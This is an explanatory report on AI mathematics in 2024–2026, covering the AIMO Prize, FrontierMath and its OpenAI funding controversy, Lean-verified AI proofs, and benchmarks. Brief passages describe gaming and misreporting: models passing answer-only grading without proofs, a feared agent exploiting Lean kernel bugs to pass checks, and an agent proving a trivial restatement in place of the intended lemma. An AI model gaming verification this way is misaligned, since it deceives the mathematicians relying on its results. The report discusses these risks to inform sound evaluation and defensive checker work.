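XTX launched the $10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize, or AIMO Prize, in November 2023 to encourage the development of a publicly shared model that can win a gold medal at the IMO. Half the money is for a grand prize. To win it, a model must read problems in the form that human contestants see, write solutions that experts can grade by the usual olympiad criteria, and reach the gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition. Its makers must also have followed the AIMO Prize's public sharing protocol by the time they collect the prize.

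The rest of the money is for progress prizes, which have simpler rules. Teams submit programs to Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, which runs them on 50 unseen problems whose answers are all whole numbers. In the third contest, each program had five hours, or about six minutes per problem, on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-center chips, and no access to outside models.

A well-known puzzle shows how a model could get full credit in such a contest without proving its answer. It asks how many regions a disc is cut into when 20 points on its edge are all joined to each other by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside. The answer is 5,036, and the grading program would check only that number. With one to five points the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a model might assume the doubling continues and answer 524,288. A model that fitted a fourth-degree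 polynomial to the same five counts would get 5,036 and be marked correct.

Team Numina won the first progress prize in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems. It fine-tuned an open DeepSeek model to reason with the help of Python code, ran it 48 times on each problem and took the most common answer. ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports an award of $131,072 and a field of 1,161 teams. For the second prize, AIMO raised the difficulty to that of national olympiads. Its announcement, quoted by Rute (2024) in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, promised problems that were "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation and guesswork would not be enough. A team from Nvidia won in 2025 with 34 of 50. It had trained one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on 540,000 problems and developed a way for a model to choose among candidate solutions.

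The limit on computing had a large effect on these scores. Nitarach (2026) notes in *Model Capability Dominates* that OpenAI's models solved all 50 problems of the second contest in a separate evaluation, where they had as much computing as they needed. The progress prizes therefore measure what an open model can do with limited computing, and are a poor guide to the best that AI can do.

The third AIMO contest used problems at IMO level. Natapong Nitarach entered with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's openly released model, and did no training. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a vote that gave confident attempts more weight picked the answer. This averaged 39.3 out of 50 over 21 runs. Nitarach then tried to improve the score, for example by instructing the model to start from small cases in some attempts and work backwards in others, hoping its mistakes would differ. No change reliably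 helped, because the instructions made individual attempts worse and random variation already made the wrong answers differ. Switching to a smaller model from the same family lowered the score by eight points.

A better way of choosing among the model's answers could still have raised scores somewhat. The contest's hosts found that gpt-oss-120b produced the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45 of the problems, while Nitarach's best run scored 42. On some problems, then, the model produced the right answer but a wrong answer got more votes.

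In April 2026, Nitarach reported a top leaderboard score of 46. According to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, first place was worth about $270,000 and a score of 47 was worth almost $1.6 million. Buzzard, who advises AIMO, replied there that the contest "has nothing to do with Lean", and the rules did not require a formal proof.

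In all three contests, the base model came from a company that was not competing for the prize: DeepSeek, Alibaba, then OpenAI. The prize money rewarded skillful use of open models more than the models themselves, and by the third contest even that skill added little. AIMO Prize's *Big news! We launched a new competition* (June 2026) announces the next contest, which addresses this by restricting entrants to three families of base models, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, whose makers publish their training data and code as well as the finished models. The contest has six IMO-style problems, and experts grade the proofs.

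### An open model wins gold

A month later Nvidia officially entered an open system in the 2026 IMO. It scored 30 of 42, one point above the cutoff for gold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. It works in ordinary language, without Lean. Three versions of a model named Nemotron 3 Ultra write several hundred candidate proofs of each problem. Two of the versions then each judge every candidate eight times. The system accepts a proof only if it gets a perfect score in all 16 judgments, and otherwise revises the best candidates for up to seven more rounds.

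The whole run took 4,800 hours of computing on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. A progress-prize entry gets five chip-hours for 50 problems, so this run used nearly a thousand times as much computing time for six. The system's own judges and a separate panel of AI models both put the total at about 32 points, two more than the human graders did. The extra points came entirely from problems 3 and 6, where both sets of AI judges had evidently missed the same errors.

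Nvidia released the trained models, the training data, the code, the submitted proofs and a benchmark of 200 new problems. This looks much like what AIMO set out to produce, a publicly shared model that wins gold under official grading. However, AIMO does not appear to have awarded the grand prize. Moshkov and colleagues mention the prize in a footnote and report no award. The money also depends on whether AIMO approved the competition and on its sharing protocol, so a gold medal and an open release are not enough on their own.

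### FrontierMath: hard problems with checkable answers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. By then, leading models were getting nearly full marks on the standard collections of school and contest problems, and those problems had been on the internet long enough for models to have trained on them. Epoch wanted much harder problems that no model had seen.

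More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original set. Elliot Glazer and colleagues, who described it in the paper *FrontierMath*, required each problem to be new and to have a definite answer that a program could easily check, such as a large whole number or an exact formula. A model that had not done the mathematics had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. When Epoch had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still have scored below 100%.

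A model taking the FrontierMath test can write and run Python code while it works. It submits its answer as a Python object, and a script compares that with the correct answer. At launch, Glazer and colleagues tested six leading models, and each solved less than 2% of the problems.

Epoch now divides the benchmark into four tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate to early research level. Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, has 50 harder problems that can take a specialist weeks to solve. By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4, and newer models have very probably passed those scores.

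The circle puzzle illustrates the main objection to this design, which is that a model can reach the right answer without proving it. It can extend a pattern, run a large computation or assume a lemma that it should have proved. Large and unusual answers rule out lucky guesses, but not educated guesses from good numerical evidence. A high score therefore shows that a model can find what is true in advanced mathematics, which is only part of what a mathematician does.

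Epoch accepted this limitation for practical reasons. Experts would need hours to grade each written proof, and they might disagree. Lean could check formal proofs, but Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that research problems need, and a model might fail because it writes poor Lean. A script grades answers in seconds, the same way for every model. AIMO also chose script-graded answers for its progress prizes, which more than a thousand teams might enter, but used expert graders for a contest with six problems.

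In January 2026 Epoch started a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. A program can still check a proposed solution. Many of the problems ask for an object with stated properties, and finding one that passes the check proves that such an object exists. The objection about answers and proofs therefore applies much less to this collection. In March GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the problems, about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.

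### OpenAI's money

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model had reached 2%. That day Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

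Epoch conceded much of the criticism. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 as a check.

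The critics had two complaints. The first was about consent, since some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for an AI company, and the only remedy for that was Epoch's apology. The second was that o3's score might be inflated, which Epoch could investigate. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. That does not establish that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the public version was a different model and had used less computing. A more direct check came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved a larger share of the Tier 4 problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld than of those OpenAI had in full, the opposite of what memorized answers would have produced.

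Even without training on the problems, a company that can read them knows what kind of mathematics the test covers and can measure its progress privately, which its competitors can't do.

### What each effort releases

The AI for Math Fund requires all code, datasets and research outputs to be open-access, with preprints in public repositories, according to the 2026 grant terms in Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*. This follows from the fund's purpose, which is to create public goods. AIMO preserves competition by letting teams work in secret until they win, but they must then share their work to receive the prize. DARPA prefers open licenses for expMath but does not require them.

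DeepSeek publishes its trained models and detailed papers but not most of its training data. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead and that openness helps attract talent. Numina used DeepSeek's work in winning its first prize, and Nvidia relied on it a good deal for its gold medal. For Nvidia's system, Moshkov and colleagues took most of their reward design from DeepSeekMath-V2 and used a later DeepSeek model to write proofs for their training data.

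Google DeepMind released the code and trained model of the first AlphaGeometry. It published a description of AlphaProof's method but did not release the trained network, probably for commercial reasons, since Google sells access to its models. The network matters more than the code here because few other groups could afford to train their own.

Epoch withholds all but a dozen sample problems from FrontierMath because models would train on public problems and the scores would lose their meaning. AIMO hides its problems during a contest for the same reason. But outsiders can't check Epoch's hidden problems for errors, and they have to trust Epoch about who has seen the answers. Epoch can publish the open problems because they have no known answers to leak.

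## Where the aims conflict and what the evidence shows

Each of these efforts defines success differently and leaves different work to the mathematician.

| Effort | Aim | Level of mathematics | What counts as success | Mathematician's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expMath | An AI co-author | Graduate textbooks to current research | Finding and proving missing lemmas, fast | Partner in use, but not in the tests |
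| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry | Programs that solve hard problems | Olympiads first, research later | A machine-checked proof | Poses the problem |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | An openly released prover | School and undergraduate contests | A proof that Lean accepts | Poses the problem |
| AI for Math Fund | Shared tools and data | Mostly research | Software and data that others use | Builds and uses the tools |
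| AIMO Prize | An open model that wins IMO gold | Olympiads | Correct answers for progress prizes, graded proofs for the grand prize | Sets problems and grades proofs |
| FrontierMath | Measuring what models can do | Advanced undergraduate to research | An answer that a script can check | Writes the problems |

Most of these efforts began before AI models started to settle famous open problems. Results from 2026 bear on several points where the efforts' aims conflict.

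### Do general models learn abstraction anyway?

DARPA founded expMath on the belief that finding reusable lemmas is a separate problem that industry was avoiding. Google DeepMind and DeepSeek expected that a system good enough at hard problems would also be useful for research. In April 2025 DARPA named a famous open problem for each of expMath's three subfields. By the end of November 2026, general models had helped to settle two of these problems, and neither solution came from an expMath team.

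On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid in smooth motion can reach infinite speed at some point. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof, and that it has passed a check in Lean. The result concerns the forced equations, in which an outside force acts on the fluid (Torres, 2026, *Navier-Stokes provenance dispute, Fields Medalists declaration, AI peer review*). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and its official problem statement allows a smooth force. OpenAI's proof therefore answers the prize question, but it does not by itself show that a fluid with no force on it can blow up.

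Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of NYU had been working on closely related equations with Anthropic's models. In August they proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, again with a smooth force. Tao (2026) explains that they extended a method of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The method starts from a known flow and adds a small, rapidly oscillating correction. The slower part of the flow amplifies the correction exponentially until it dominates the flow, and the method then adds the next one. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning of this work, and OpenAI denied it. The dispute matters here because a result that agents reach by starting from a human strategy is weaker evidence that models can find such strategies themselves. In November Alpöge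 and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

They did so on 20 November, the day Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how far the distribution of primes strays from its expected pattern. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalized hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions, but the certificate covers only the original.

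Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, traces this run of results back to May, when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

All this refutes the simple version of DARPA's premise, that general models could not reach such problems without a dedicated method for abstraction. The Euler proof also contains ideas that others can reuse, since its method works for several fluid equations, though people supplied the core of that method. The Riemann proof is harder to judge. It adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for an analogue of the hypothesis in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov used a function that vanishes many times over at the points he wanted to count.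 Repeated vanishing has a natural meaning for functions, because one can differentiate them, but not for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute by chaining together theta lifts, which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. If this substitute works elsewhere, it is an abstraction in DARPA's sense.

Nobody knows yet whether it does. Williams judges the proof too long, broad and rough to tell. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

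Shafto's February 2026 slides, in which he dismissed most AI mathematics as "hammer and chisel" work, also place the field in a "First Proof age", named after a set of research questions, with a "Fields medal age" and a "Millennium prize age" to come. Taken in order, his guesses for the two later ages were 2026 and 2027–2028. His Millennium prize guess was too cautious, since Navier–Stokes was solved in September, but it was closer than most. Williams notes that superforecasters had given a 10% chance of any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently speculated about 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

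Shafto's description of the method may still prove more accurate than his dates. A direct test would be to give a prover lemmas from the Riemann library and see whether they help with unrelated number theory problems more than an equal number of ordinary Mathlib lemmas do. If a few of them shorten many proofs, general models are already producing what DARPA wants. If they are useful only in the proof they came from, expMath still has a problem to work on, though a less urgent one than it seemed in 2025.

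### Finding proofs and checking them

expMath and AlphaProof both require proofs in Lean. The models that won olympiad gold in 2025 and 2026 worked in ordinary language and relied on people or other models to judge the result.

In the best-documented cases from 2026, a model found the argument before it was formalized in Lean. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents had their Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. Anthropic describes a similar sequence for an earlier, partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. Two of its mathematicians examined Claude's argument while Claude and another member of staff wrote the Lean version. For the Riemann hypothesis itself, discovery is harder to separate from formalization, because the Lean code is the only version Alpöge has published.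 Still, the evidence favors autoformalization over the view that a prover must reason in Lean.

The Riemann proof met Shafto's four challenges for translation with very different degrees of success. Alpöge had an advantage in ensuring that the formal statement means the same as the informal one, because Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*:

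```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the function is undefined but Lean assigns it a value by convention. A number theorist can check two lines like these, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement.

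Mathlib has no such statement for a new research paper. For the existing literature, Shafto suggests deriving consequences of the formal version and comparing them with those the author draws. With the lemma about prime factors, an author would use the fact that *N* + 1 has a prime factor. That does not follow from the faulty version with `m < 1`, so the comparison would expose the error.

Shafto proposes training models to fill in what authors leave out, with gaps that get progressively larger. Judging by the 17 hours for Navier–Stokes, the best models had become very good at this by September.

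Checking that an accepted proof really proves its claim became more urgent as models improved. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that 2026 saw a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. People worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. He built a checker, con-leche, and formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof. The communities ran it on the Riemann proof along with several other checkers written in different programming languages, so an error would go undetected only if all of them missed it.

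The Riemann proof falls short on informalization. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. If so, expMath's requirement that a system explain its proofs in natural language now looks more important than its requirement for speed.

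On the day Alpöge released his code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, and four days later mathematicians were still working through it. Lean has an obvious advantage for arguments this long. Its advantage for short proofs is less clear. One could settle the question by formalizing a few hundred AI proofs that expert graders had accepted and counting how many had gaps. If almost none did, formalizing every routine lemma would be hard to justify.

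### How much should the mathematician steer?

expMath promises a co-author but evaluates its systems without a human partner. One of its own teams has built software whose main feature such a test would ignore. Lea, from NYU, lets a mathematician edit a proof, change the strategy or rewrite a planned lemma while the AI agents are still working. With most other systems, people state a target and inspect the result.

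*Lea* reports a case study in which a mathematician used Lea to formalize a classical identity about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers. The number 4 has five: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. A partition can be drawn as rows of dots, and its Durfee square is the largest square that fits in the top left corner. This square has side 2 for 2+2 and side 1 for the other four. Sorting partitions by the size of their Durfee squares gives a formula for counting them all. The argument is easy to follow on a diagram, but Mathlib does not define such diagrams, so a Lean proof has to spell out many small facts that a reader would see in the drawing.

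The mathematician outlined the argument in a few chat messages, and Lea, running GPT-5.5, produced a complete proof over three sessions. It took 28 human messages, most of which simply approved a definition or approach the agent had proposed. Only one step needed substantive correction. Near the end, an agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the intended one, and Lean accepted the proof because the restatement was true. The finished code closely followed the mathematician's outline but still needed tidying to meet Mathlib's standards.

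This shows that close control can work, at least for one known theorem, but not that it works better, because nobody gave the same task to an autonomous system. The case for control rests more on what mathematicians want. In a 2026 survey by Katherine Collins and colleagues, which *Lea* cites, 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control of formalization. Two thirds wanted to keep the high-level strategy and delegate the mechanical work. A tool meant for these people should take their preferences into account, though the control they prefer could give them worse results.

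The year's famous results support both sides. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work on the Riemann hypothesis with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So autonomy seems to be enough for many problems, but an expert guided the proof of the most famous one, and that guidance may have been essential or may only have saved time. To find out, researchers could give a group of mathematicians comparable problems, let them steer the system on half and only pose the question on the rest, and record the time and the errors. A few months later, the mathematicians would have to explain each proof to a colleague, a step that matters most if Collas is right that understanding is the real product of mathematics.

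Lea also has a modest safeguard against unfaithful translation. In its version for the writing tool Overleaf, the software can mark a theorem as "verified", but only a mathematician can mark it "audited", after reading the formal statement. If the statement or anything it depends on later changes, the mark disappears. This human check is the step that catches a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and a fully automated evaluation leaves it out.

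### Answers, lemmas and open problems

FrontierMath uses scripts to grade final answers, which takes little effort but doesn't distinguish a proof from a good guess. expMath's evaluators plan to remove lemmas from papers instead. The most similar published test is *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026).

LemmaBench collects lemmas from a single week's new preprints to keep its problems newer than the models' training data. A lemma often depends on definitions from elsewhere in its paper, so a language model gathers these and adds them to the statement. Another model tries to prove the lemma in ordinary language, and a language model judge grades the attempt. The first round started with 376 lemmas from the last week of August 2025, of which about 240 were self-contained with the definitions added. GPT-5 scored 12.3%, DeepSeek-R1 11.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%.

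In that round, each model judged its own proofs. Experts reviewed a sample of the proofs that passed and agreed with 67% to 83% of the verdicts, depending on the model. They agreed with 83% of GPT-5's, so its real success rate was probably closer to 10% than 12%. Later rounds used preprints from February and April 2026, and the best score rose to 40.8%.

Peyronnet and colleagues tested models that any mathematician could use and gave them one attempt at each lemma, while OpenAI ran thousands of agents for days. This difference explains why LemmaBench's scores may seem low for a year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. LemmaBench is the better guide to what an ordinary researcher could have expected that spring, although newer models have very probably surpassed its scores.

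LemmaBench also measures only half of what DARPA wants, because the model is given the lemma and only has to prove it. The results don't show whether a model can find the right statement to prove, which is the part that requires decomposition.

Shafto named the early months of 2026 after First Proof, a set of ten questions that experts wrote for a single one-week evaluation. The questions are much closer to research than contest problems are, but ten is very few. If a system solved five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 24% to 76%. Repeating the evaluation every six months, as expMath's schedule requires, would also be expensive.

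Unsolved problems have no answers to leak. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean, also makes them easy to grade. But a mistranslated conjecture may be easy to prove, so an expert has to read the statement behind each apparent success. The scores are also hard to interpret, since nobody knows, for example, how many of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve are within reach. A developer can also announce its successes without reporting its failures. OpenAI was unusually forthcoming in reporting that its September effort used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted, only 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes.

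Many mathematicians object to making solved problems the goal. In September, 25 Fields medalists called AI companies' benchmark-driven approach "severely misaligned" with the aims of mathematics, as Torres reports. Around the same time, students at Caltech were planning a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would attack open problems with AI. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, and roughly as many people applied to take part or judge. The two sides then agreed on a different task, finding new proofs of old results whose existing proofs are long and hard to understand, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Success at this task is harder to score because someone has to decide whether the new proof is clearer.

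The expMath team at UC Irvine and USC plans to measure how well AI helps mathematicians, which none of these benchmarks does. To learn more than whether people like the software, the team would have to compare work done with and without it. The team would also have to measure more than speed, because speed alone would overstate the benefit to a mathematician who finishes a proof sooner but cannot explain it.
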